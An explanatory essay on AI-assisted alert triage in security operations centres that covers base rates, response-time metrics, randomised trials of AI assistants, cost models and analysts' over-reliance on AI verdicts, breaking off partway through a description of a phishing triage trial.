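# AI in cyber defence: faster response, the risk of over-reliance, and what calibration and monitoring require

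## How security alerts are handled and where AI takes part

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and starts the response to them. Some organisations staff their own SOC and others hire an outside provider. The team works from alerts, which are automated notices of possible attacks, and most turn out not to be attacks. Reading them takes people a long time, so SOCs have handed part of the work to software and, increasingly, to AI. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew 444 responses, found AI or machine-learning tools in 79% of SOCs, although only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

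AI is attractive here because it could speed up the response to an attack. An attacker can start probing other machines within minutes of getting in, while the alert is still in a queue. But AI may not shorten the response, or it may do so by leading analysts to trust output they should check. Analysts over-rely on AI when they accept a wrong verdict that they would have caught without it. A wrong verdict of "harmless" is the most worrying, because a closed alert may not be checked again.

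### The path of one alert

Security alerts begin with events. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. Network monitors record events in traffic, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records them on individual computers, and a security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers the logs in one place where analysts can search them. When events match a detection rule or look unusual enough, the system raises an alert.

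People write many of the detection rules by hand, and how they word a rule greatly affects how much work analysts have later. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules matching general characteristics of malicious behaviour, which are meant to widen coverage, also made significantly more work for analysts. Some of the noise in a SOC therefore results from a choice to accept more alerts in order to miss fewer attacks.

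A tier 1 analyst, often a junior one, triages the alert, deciding whether to close it as harmless or pass it on. Tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 passes on, tracing which machines and accounts the activity touched. Tier 3 analysts do forensic work, handle the largest incidents, and hunt for attackers that no alert has revealed. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hype to ROI* that no formal standard prescribes these tiers. In their version, tier 1 analysts have at most two years' experience and tier 3 analysts have at least six. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes four tiers.

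Once analysts confirm an attack, the next step is containment, which means stopping it from spreading, for example by isolating a computer or locking an account. NIST suggests that organisations consider letting security software do some of this automatically, and recommends that incident handlers also be able to choose and carry out containment by hand. Shutting down a critical service may need a decision from the organisation's leadership. Eradication then removes the attacker's files and fixes the weakness the attacker used. In recovery, technical staff restore the affected systems, often from clean backups, and confirm that they work normally.

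In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed one such case at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker found a misconfigured database server that accepted an outside connection, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it, at least one of them malicious. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. Analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, opened a ticket, confirmed the malicious download and suspended related servers. On 23 December they restored an image of the server for forensic study and shut it down.

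The security operations centre that Yang and colleagues studied has nine members. Over the four years they examined, its network monitor alone raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. Nine people cannot read that many alerts, and since 2020 a router has automatically blocked the addresses behind some of them in real time. Triage of these alerts could not have caught every attack, because 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period were not detectable from them. These figures come from one facility with an unusually open research network, and they exclude alerts from individual computers.

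### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and language-model agents

AI can improve detection before an alert is raised, or help decide afterwards which alerts deserve a person's time. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides the work that follows an alert into filtering alerts out, ranking those that remain, joining related alerts into one account of an attack, and helping analysts interpret and write up what they find. Only a small subset of the survey's 87 core studies offer evidence from working security operations centres. Most tested their systems on public benchmarks or in simulation.

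A classifier learns from past alerts that people have labelled as malicious or harmless. It learns to compute a score from an alert's features, such as the rule that fired, the machine and the hour, and the SOC picks a threshold above which alerts go to an analyst. Classifiers take little computing power to run, but they need labels from the environment in which they will work, and those labels are less clear-cut than they seem. At the Illinois facility, at least 27% of alerts came from attacks that failed, and 49% were what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, in which the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The label "malicious" covers both failed and successful attacks, which can look much alike in the logs.

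Anomaly detectors need no labelled attacks. They model normal activity and flag departures from it, a strategy that *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) described as declaring everything unusual suspect. This gives them some chance of catching an attack method nobody has seen before. But it also means they can flag harmless activity that is unusual, such as an administrator doing emergency repairs at midnight, and miss an intruder with a stolen password, whose activity may look ordinary.

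Classifiers and anomaly detectors process an alert by a fixed procedure and do not look for more evidence when what they have is insufficient. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) can. It reads the alert, runs a series of searches, choosing each one after reading the last result, and gives a verdict with a written justification that an analyst can inspect. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which one agent routes the alert to a suitable workflow, others query the SIEM and identity records for evidence, and a last one writes the verdict and suggests follow-up questions. If any workflow escalates, the alert counts as needing action.

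Letting an AI agent choose what to look up also gives it a new way to make mistakes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity through a live SIEM and gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, to five common agent designs. All five ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and each closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts as harmless. Judging from the traces, one reason may be that the agents treated an empty search result as grounds for closing an alert, when it shows only that one particular search found nothing. One design dismissed 30.3% of attacks when at least one search returned records, and 98.6% when all its searches came back empty. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones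 to wrong ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own design with three agents. One commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This is a striking improvement, but the test conditions favoured the design. The researchers had learned from errors on the same alerts they later used for scoring. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that, in this sample, never fired on harmless activity. A filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. Nobody would have known to write that filter beforehand, but the experiment is still better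 evidence of how agents fail than of how rarely a good one would fail in a real SOC.

### A worked example: 2,000 alerts a day

Percentages like these are easy to misread, so here is an example with invented numbers. A SOC gets 2,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are attacks. An analyst needs 10 minutes to review an alert, and a careful analyst recognises 90% of the attacks they review. Before the analysts see the alerts, an AI system flags some for review and closes the rest.

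| | Attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags for review | 19 | 99 | 118 |
| AI closes | 1 | 1,881 | 1,882 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

The 99 harmless alerts the AI flags are false positives, and the one attack it closes is a false negative. Recall is the share of attacks the AI flags, here 19 of 20, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are attacks, 19 of 118, or 16%. The base rate is the share of all alerts that are attacks, 20 of 2,000, or 1%.

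Without AI, reviewing all 2,000 alerts at 10 minutes each takes 333 analyst-hours a day, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. With AI, reviewing the 118 flagged alerts takes about 20 hours. The alert volume in this example is fairly high. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000. It also reports a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation, so the 10 minutes assumed here represents a quick review. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, uses the same arithmetic to show that 4,500 alerts at 10 minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts.

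Analysts recognise 18 of the 20 attacks if they review all 2,000 alerts, and about 17 (90% of 19) if they review only the ones the AI flags. Reviewing only the flagged alerts saves 313 hours of work a day but misses about one more attack. Hardly any SOC has 42 analysts to spare for triage, though. A team with 20 hours a day would find about 17 attacks with the AI, but only about one if it picked alerts at random without it.

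This example assumes that the analyst's 90% stays constant, but it may change. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes earlier studies in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, and in which participants trained on alarms that were 52% real later caught more threats than those trained on alarms that were 12% real. The AI might therefore improve the analyst's performance, since it raises the share of attacks in the queue from 1% to 16%. It might also worsen that performance if the analyst begins to rely on the AI's opinion.

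The base rate matters more than intuition suggests. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the share of harmless alerts that the AI flags (99 of 1,980, or 5%). Then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With b at 1%, this gives the 16% precision above. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the AI's precision would rise to 81% in a sample like that of Tsegai and colleagues, where 18% of alerts were attacks. At the Illinois facility, where the base rate was 0.01%, precision would fall to 0.2%, or about one attack in every 530 flagged alerts. The base rate also depends heavily on what counts as an attack. If the facility counted failed attempts too, its base rate would jump from 0.01% to more than 25%. The worked example is simplified because it treats every alert as either an attack or harmless and every attack as a single alert.

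Axelsson made the underlying argument in 1999 for systems that scan raw audit records. He assumed a million records a day, including two intrusions that left ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what such a system can do. The same is true in the worked example, where raising the AI's recall from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 16% to 17%, while halving the false-positive rate increases it to 28%.

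Because few alerts are real attacks, a verdict of "harmless" is usually right. Of the 1,882 alerts the AI closes, 1,881 are harmless, so its closures are right 99.95% of the time. That accuracy is not a good reason to stop checking them, because a program that closed all 2,000 alerts without reading any would be right 99% of the time and would miss every attack.

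## What faster response means and how much of it AI delivers

"Faster response" can refer to several intervals, and AI may shorten one without shortening the others. In an invented example, an attacker logs in to an employee's computer with a stolen password at 09:00. Security software raises an alert at 09:20. An analyst opens it at 10:00 and confirms the attack at 10:45. A manager then has to approve isolating the computer, which the analyst does at 11:15. Technicians restore the machine and close the case at 15:00 the next day.

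| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First entry | Alert | 20 minutes |
| Time to pick up | Alert | Analyst opens the alert | 40 minutes |
| Time to investigate | Analyst opens the alert | Verdict | 45 minutes |
| Time to contain | Verdict | Computer isolated | 30 minutes |
| Time to resolve | First entry | Case closed | 30 hours |

The attacker was free to act for 2 hours and 15 minutes, from first entry to containment. That is the interval a SOC most needs to shorten, but SOCs often report a different one. Casoria and colleagues use definitions from SOC-CMM, a framework that practitioners use to measure a SOC's maturity. It defines "mean time to respond" as the time from identifying an incident to handing it over to incident response, so the measurement ends before containment. Other organisations use the same abbreviation, MTTR,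 for mean time to resolve, which includes repairs. At the Illinois research facility, six weeks passed between the break-in and the server's shutdown, but analysts had blocked the server's traffic before then, so that figure is a poor measure of how quickly they stopped the attack.

### The attacker's clock

Defenders need to respond within the breakout time, which is how long an attacker takes to move from the first machine to others. CrowdStrike (2026), a US security company, reports that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. The average in 2024 was 48 minutes, so defenders had about 40% less time in 2025, a change the company describes as a 65% increase in speed. In one intrusion, the attacker began stealing data within four minutes of first entry. In the example above, an average attacker would reach a second machine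 at 09:29, half an hour before the analyst opened the alert.

Stealing data usually takes longer. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) reports that 72 minutes passed between first entry and data theft in the fastest attacks the company's incident responders handled. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that this figure describes only the fastest quarter of intrusions, which had taken 285 minutes a year earlier. The data come from more than 750 major cases between October 2024 and September 2025.

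Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, puts the median time between break-in and hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The time has fallen because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The figure does not include the time the second group then takes to do damage. Defenders who received an alert about minor malware once had hours before a more dangerous group arrived, but may now have almost no time.

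Other attackers may stay in a network for months. Kutscher also reports that median dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage and for North Korean workers who get IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to these cases, and notes that intruders often hide in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which typically lack software that would record an intruder's activity. Faster triage does not help detect intruders who have not set off an alert.

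AI triage can therefore help most with attacks that raise an alert and then take several minutes to a few hours to do serious harm. A 27-second breakout is too fast for any human review, and in a 122-day espionage case the difficulty is noticing the intruder.

All three companies sell security products or services and draw on their own investigations, which may not resemble the attacks an average organisation faces. Their methods also change. In August, a second report from CrowdStrike (2026) described China-linked groups exploiting critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. Unlike earlier editions, it includes automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), so some of any apparent acceleration between editions could come from the new way of counting.

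### Trials of AI-assisted investigation

Randomised trials give the best evidence on whether AI speeds up investigation, because assigning the AI by chance should leave the groups otherwise alike. Microsoft ran two on its own product, Security Copilot, an assistant built on a large language model. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports both, one with 149 novices in October 2023 and one with 147 security professionals the following winter. Everyone used Microsoft's investigation console, and half of each group also had Copilot. Participants investigated two staged attacks, one with ransomware and one in which fraudsters took over a mailbox, then wrote an incident summary and answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response.

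Professionals with Copilot were 22% faster in the headline result, or 23.1% in the detailed results, and 7% more accurate. The changes in time varied a great deal by task:

| Task | Professionals with Copilot | Novices with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Incident summary | 46.2% faster | 28.5% faster (not significant) |
| Incident report | 20.5% faster | 16.7% faster |
| Script analysis | 10.1% faster (not significant) | 22.0% faster |
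| Response | 26.3% slower | 19.2% faster (not significant) |
| All tasks | 23.1% faster | 25.9% faster |

("Not significant" here means at the 5% level.)

These percentages compare the time Copilot users took with the time the control group would have needed to match their accuracy, which Edelman and colleagues estimated from the control group's own data. This is a reasonable way to compare a careful group with a hasty one, but the percentages are not differences in clock time, so a SOC that buys the tool should not expect its recorded times to fall by the same amount. Among the novices, the control group finished only 5 minutes later than the Copilot group, partly because many in the control group gave up and guessed. The novices who had Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes, so analysts' own impressions appear to be poor evidence of how much time a tool saves.

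Professionals were only slightly more accurate with Copilot, scoring 9.74 out of 15 against 9.07 without it, and almost all of the gain came from the questions about scripts. Novices gained much more, answering 35% more questions correctly. Professionals saved the most time on summaries, but participants could paste in the one Copilot had written. A language model graded the summaries by counting how many of 15 key facts each contained. Professionals with Copilot included 6.95 on average, and those without it included 4.67. The researchers did not ask the model to check for unsupported claims, so a summary that mixed invented details with the right facts would have lost no marks for content.

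The response questions were the part of the trial closest to containment, and the only part where Copilot slowed professionals down. This may be because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and this was by far the shortest task. Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), a separate trial, found that Copilot users took 25.13% longer to answer multiple-choice questions. The gap was widest on the first question, and without that question there was no statistically significant difference. Both results are consistent with a fixed delay from loading and learning the tool, which a faster product and some practice could remove. The security trial did not measure time to containment, because it asked people what the right response was and did not have them isolate a computer or lock an account.

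The gains are larger in *Beyond the Hype* (2025), in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, tested investigation software from the company Dropzone AI. The Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience to investigate two alerts with or without the software. The first alert was about an Amazon cloud storage bucket, and the second was about failed logins to a Microsoft identity service. People with the software were 45% faster and 22% more accurate on the first alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the second. People without it also seemed to tire, since their reports became 27% less detailed during the study, while the assisted group's reports stayed as detailed or became slightly more so.

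Dropzone is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project. The alliance says that its own analysts interpreted the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content. Dropzone AI (2025) calls the study independent but also says the company released it "in partnership with" the alliance. The trial would be more convincing if an organisation with no tie to Dropzone repeated it.

A greater limitation is that participants investigated alerts that had already been picked out as suspicious. The alliance, quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), described the study as concerning escalated alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding." Two such alerts cannot show how often AI-assisted analysts would close a real attack as harmless. With only two alerts, the result also depends heavily on how well the software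 happens to handle those particular cases.

Together, the trials make it likely that AI helps people investigate a given case faster, at least when the case suits the tool. Microsoft tested a product from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since, so its figures may understate what current tools can do. The trials are weaker evidence about what happens in a SOC, where analysts choose which cases to investigate and have their usual tools, which the professionals in Microsoft's trial had to do without.

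### Records from working organisations

Microsoft's researchers also studied live operations, and in November 2024 they reported that organisations which adopted generative AI had a 30.13% shorter mean time to resolve a security incident. They noted that this is a correlation and that differences they could not observe prevent a causal conclusion. For example, an organisation that buys an AI assistant may also have hired analysts or cleaned up its detection rules in the same months. The result held under several ways of modelling the data, but none can fully correct for unmeasured changes like these.

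Resolution time is also an ambiguous sign of success, because analysts who closed more real attacks as harmless would resolve incidents faster too. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up also from Microsoft, checked whether quality had suffered by measuring how often analysts had to reopen an incident. Organisations using the AI had 68.44% fewer reopened incidents in the filtered data, but without the filtering the reduction was 18.9% and not statistically significant.

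Even the larger figure would be weak evidence of accuracy. Analysts reopen an incident when they learn that the first verdict was wrong. If they close an attack as harmless and the attacker stays quiet, they may not discover the mistake for months, and until then it counts as a success.

People tend to overstate such findings when they repeat them. In a marketing document, Microsoft cites the 30% reduction in time to resolution as "enabling faster threat containment", although the study did not measure containment.

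The World Economic Forum has relayed a larger claim, that organisations using AI extensively in security deal with a data breach 80 days sooner and pay $1.9 million less for it. The figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. IBM, which sells both AI and older kinds of automation, sponsored the research, and the Ponemon Institute carried it out. The report compares breached organisations that used AI and automation extensively with those that used none. It does not separate the effect of AI from that of older automation, and the heavy users may well have already had larger security budgets and better records of their systems. The trials saved only minutes per case, so it is also hard to attribute an 80-day difference to those savings.

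### From a faster verdict to earlier containment

Suppose an assistant shortens the 45-minute investigation in the opening example by 23%, as Copilot did for professionals. The analyst reaches a verdict about 10 minutes sooner, and the time from entry to containment falls from 135 minutes to 125, or by 8%. In general, if a step takes up a share s of the total time and AI shortens that step by a fraction g, then

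reduction in total time = s × g

Investigation takes a third of the total time here, so even an instant verdict would leave the attacker 90 minutes.

This calculation leaves out the queue, where AI could help far more. An analyst who needs 10 minutes for each alert can handle 6 an hour. If 5.4 arrive per hour at random moments, alerts pile up whenever several come close together. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from alert to verdict as

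1 / (alerts the analyst can handle per hour − alerts that arrive per hour)

which is 1 / (6 − 5.4) hours, or 100 minutes. Only 10 of those are work and the rest is waiting. If AI cuts the work to 7.5 minutes, the analyst can handle 8 alerts an hour, and the average falls to 1 / (8 − 5.4) hours, or 23 minutes. A 25% saving in work has become a 77% saving in time. The formula assumes a single analyst who takes alerts in order and whose handling times vary a good deal, so the exact figures would not carry over to a real team. But the general effect does: a SOC that is close to overload gains much more from a small saving per alert than one with time to spare. The trials could not detect this benefit, because their participants had no queue.

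An AI agent could also start on each alert as soon as it arrives. In the example, it might begin at 09:20 and reach a verdict at 09:23. If a manager still took 30 minutes to approve the isolation, the analyst would isolate the computer at 09:53. The attacker's time would fall by 61%, from 135 minutes to 53, and the wait for approval would be more than half of what remained. A faster agent would save at most 3 more minutes.

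Whether saving those 82 minutes prevents any harm depends on what the attacker would have done in that time. Containment at 09:53 is 24 minutes too late to stop an attacker who breaks out in 29 minutes, but it comes before data theft that begins 72 minutes into the attack. The 10 minutes that an assistant like Copilot would save in this example would prevent neither the breakout nor the theft. Damage tends to come in jumps, when the attacker reaches another machine or copies the data, so the same percentage cut in response time can prevent a great deal of harm or none. To beat a 29-minute breakout here, the SOC would have to let software isolate the computer without waiting for the manager, which has its own risks.

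Repair time limits the gain in the same way. The full case took 30 hours to resolve, so saving 82 minutes shortens it by less than 5%. A SOC that tracked only time to resolve would hardly notice that it had cut the time the attacker had by more than half.

### The attacks missing from the average

An average response time covers only the attacks that somebody responded to, so it is a poor way to judge a tool that may cause analysts to miss some. In the earlier worked example, analysts recognised 18 of the day's 20 attacks if they reviewed every alert, and about 17 if they reviewed only what the AI flagged. Suppose that, counting from first entry, unaided analysts contain the attacks they recognise in 4 hours on average, and aided analysts in 2.5. Suppose also that the attacks either group misses come to light after 240 hours, when the damage becomes obvious.

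| | Analysts review every alert | Analysts review what the AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks recognised | 18 | 17 |
| Mean time to contain these | 4 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Attacks missed | 2 | 3 |
| Mean time to contain all 20 | 27.6 hours | 38.1 hours |

The SOC's reported average falls by 37.5%. But the average over all 20 attacks rises by 38%, because one more attack goes on for 240 hours:

without AI: (18 × 4 + 2 × 240) / 20 = 27.6 hours

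with AI: (17 × 2.5 + 3 × 240) / 20 = 38.1 hours

With these numbers, the AI makes the full average worse whenever the missed attacks last longer than 29.5 hours. The assumed 240 hours, or ten days, is if anything modest, given the median dwell time of 14 days in Mandiant's cases.

Using a median instead of a mean would not reveal the problem. The median attack still takes 4 hours without the AI and 2.5 hours with it, since the missed attacks are a small minority in both cases. The statistics may remain misleading even after a missed attack is discovered. Casoria and colleagues measure response time from the moment someone identifies the incident, so an attack that went undetected for ten days and then took analysts an hour to hand over would count as a one-hour response. A better measure would be the share of all known attacks that the SOC contained within a deadline, counting from first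 entry. Missing an attack could then never improve the score, although the SOC would still have to find out about the attacks it missed.

A good reply to this argument is that the comparison favours the unaided SOC by assuming it has the 42 analysts needed to review every alert. A team of ten has 80 hours a day and can review only 480 of the 2,000 alerts. If it chose them at random, it would see about 5 of the 20 attacks and recognise about 4. The other 16 would last 240 hours, making the average for all 20 about 193 hours. With the AI, the same team could review every flagged alert in 20 hours and cut that average to 38.1 hours.

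Real teams start with the alerts marked most severe rather than choosing at random, so an unaided team of ten would probably catch more than 4 attacks. But it would have to catch about 17 to match the AI, and severity labels are unlikely to be accurate enough for that. On these numbers, the AI makes a fully staffed SOC slightly worse and an understaffed one far better, and few SOCs are fully staffed in this sense. The reply is therefore a convincing argument for using AI. However, the average response time is still not good evidence that AI helps, because the reported figure would fall from 4 hours to 2.5 in both SOCs.

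### What the saved time is worth

Time saved on alerts also has to pay for the AI. Casoria and colleagues, whose research received no specific grant, built a cost model to find out when it does, using model prices from September 2026. They assume that AI lets an analyst finish a task in 75% of the usual time when its answer is right. When the answer is wrong, the analyst notices only at the end and has to redo the whole task by hand, so the task takes 175% of the usual time. If E is the share of right answers, then

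average time per task = E × 0.75 + (1 − E) × 1.75

of what it would be without AI. The most accurate model they consider is right 92% of the time, which gives 0.83. The 25% saving has shrunk to 17%. At 87% accuracy the saving is 12%, and at 75% there is none. A model that is right 58% of the time makes the analyst 17% slower.

The saving then has to cover the price of running the model and one-off costs such as training staff and changing procedures. Casoria and colleagues simulated six kinds of model, running 10,000 simulations for each set of conditions with varied values for the uncertain inputs, and found most configurations unprofitable. When analysts checked every answer, only accurate models rented through a cloud service were reliably profitable, and only if the SOC was fairly sure of its figures and one-off costs stayed below about 10% of what it already spent on the work. A SOC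 with 1,000 alerts a day generally lost money by running a model on processors it rented itself.

Several of the assumptions are debatable. The 25% time saving is roughly the midpoint of a range that comes mainly from Microsoft's own trial and its live-operations study, so this independent model has the same weaknesses as the vendor's evidence. The accuracy figures come largely from multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, and many of the models tested are now obsolete. A current model might do better, but exam answers are also easier to score than alert investigations. In the simulated SOC, all 208 alerts that reach analysts each day are real incidents, which leaves out the harmless alerts that take up so much of a real SOC's time.

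The model also leaves out the main reason for wanting a faster response, which is to limit the damage from an attack. It counts analysts' wages and excludes the work of containment, so it assigns no extra value to stopping an attack before the attacker copies any data. A SOC could lose money by this measure and still save money overall if the AI helped it prevent one expensive breach. Other assumptions favour the AI: in the main simulations, analysts catch every wrong answer and the AI never causes them to miss an attack.

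That last assumption matters most in the scenario where AI looks most profitable. If correct answers need no human time, the most accurate models remain profitable even when one-off costs reach 80 to 90% of existing spending. But without human review, nobody catches the wrong answers. Casoria and colleagues compare the potential savings with the average cost of a data breach in the United States, which they take as $10.22 million. With the most accurate cloud model, the simulated SOC would save enough to pay for one such breach about every seven years. If the AI's mistakes let attackers in more often than that, it would be cheaper to keep paying people to read the alerts.

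## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

In a trial that Microsoft published in 2025, security analysts missed 46% of malicious emails that an AI had labelled "harmless", compared with 17% when they saw no label. The cost model of Casoria and colleagues assumes that analysts catch every wrong answer an AI gives them, which is too optimistic, at least when the AI wrongly reports that nothing is the matter.

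Accepting a wrong verdict counts as over-reliance only if the analyst would have judged better without the AI. If they would have made the same mistake alone, the AI didn't help, but it didn't make things worse. Looser definitions are common. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes instructions for a language model that sorts reports of AI incidents. The instructions exclude cases in which an AI system only made an error, but include any case in which people accepted wrong output without questioning it. Incident reports can rarely show whether those people would have done better alone.

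### Trust, heavy use, bias and complacency

Trust is an attitude, whereas over-reliance depends on what people do and how it turns out. An analyst who distrusts a tool may still accept its verdicts when 60 alerts are waiting at the end of a shift, and one who thinks highly of it may still open the logs every time. But attitudes do affect behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-labelled suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct the wrong ones if they had a more favourable view of AI or if a correction took extra effort. The effect of effort is worrying for a SOC, where agreeing that an alert is harmless takes almost no work and disagreeing usually means starting an investigation.

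An analyst could consult an AI on every alert and still decide well, so heavy use is not in itself over-reliance. In CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, analysts at the security company eSentire worked with a language model for ten months. They preferred to get evidence and context from it and make the decision themselves. That sounds like a healthy way to use the tool, but their preference does not show how often their decisions were right.

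Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether language models defer too much to security software, describes the two kinds of error that psychologists attribute to this bias in people. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when an analyst locks an employee's account because an AI wrongly reported a break-in. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, such as when an analyst never looks at a compromised server because no alert mentioned it. Accepting a wrong verdict of "harmless" has elements of both, because the analyst follows explicit advice to do nothing.

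Complacency is a failure to check. A complacent analyst might accept 100 verdicts unread and be right every time because the AI was. An analyst can also over-rely without being complacent, by reading the evidence carefully and then deferring to the AI anyway. More time per alert might help the complacent analyst but would do little for the deferential one. In practice, complacency and deference are hard to separate. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part.

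The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting an AI's output when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. False alarms are a frequent cause. Under-reliance may well be more common than over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. However, such a comparison depends on how often the advice is correct, because more correct advice gives people more chances to reject it.

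The same tool may lead some analysts to over-rely and others to under-rely. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports that, in a simulated SOC, people who saw the AI do well early on drifted towards accepting almost all its advice. People who met misleading advice early kept overruling the AI, even after its advice improved. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Not all the participants were professional analysts, and everyone worked with the AI, so there is no unaided group for comparison. Malamas and Koutras also write that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some could have met errors earlier than others.

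### A measure of over-reliance

The definition contains a counterfactual, namely what the analyst would have decided alone. Nobody can observe that for an analyst who has already seen the AI's verdict, but an experimenter can estimate it by giving the same cases to similar people without AI:

over-reliance = error rate when the AI is wrong − error rate of unaided people on the same cases

In Microsoft's trial, this is 46% − 17%, or 29 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the figure would include errors the AI didn't cause, on emails that fool people anyway.

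Experimenters also have to find enough cases where the AI is wrong. In the first worked example, where an AI closed 1,882 alerts a day and one of them was an attack, analysts would have to review more than 94,000 closed alerts to come across 50 wrong verdicts. So experimenters usually have to plant wrong verdicts on cases whose true answer they know.

Another approach is to record each person's own answer, then show them the AI's verdict and count how many switch from right to wrong. Unlike a comparison of groups, this reveals individual changes of mind. But it also changes the behaviour being measured, because asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, as *Trusting the Tool* notes.

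Asking analysts whether they over-rely on AI is much cheaper, but we learn very little from it. Swimlane, a company that sells security automation, surveyed 500 security professionals and leaders in Britain and the United States whose organisations use AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, 92% were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete recommendation. They might be right about the recommendations they have in mind, but people do not remember errors they failed to notice. They seem less sure of their colleagues. According to TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*, about one in five said their biggest worry was their team relying too much on AI.

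### Microsoft's phishing triage trial

The best evidence on over-reliance among security analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono, a Microsoft researcher, tested an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. He recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each to judge whether 25 emails were malicious. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless.

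Each analyst was randomly assigned to one of three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group had no AI and saw their emails in random order. The 56 in the aided group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation, with the emails the agent had called malicious listed first. The other 59 saw their emails in the same order as the aided group, but without the verdicts, and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

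The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. To make a wrong "harmless" verdict, he reversed the verdict on a malicious email and attached a generic explanation that suited a genuine message. A fake Microsoft 365 email, for example, got the explanation for a real one. Each queue contained five "malicious" verdicts and 20 "harmless" verdicts, with one wrong verdict of each kind. Bono told the aided group to expect roughly these error rates, 20% and 5%.

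Analysts scored four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Bono ranked them by combined accuracy and speed, and paid $85 to the top tenth and $35 to most of the rest. They therefore had a reason to hurry, as analysts in a real SOC often do, and a moderate reason to avoid missing attacks.

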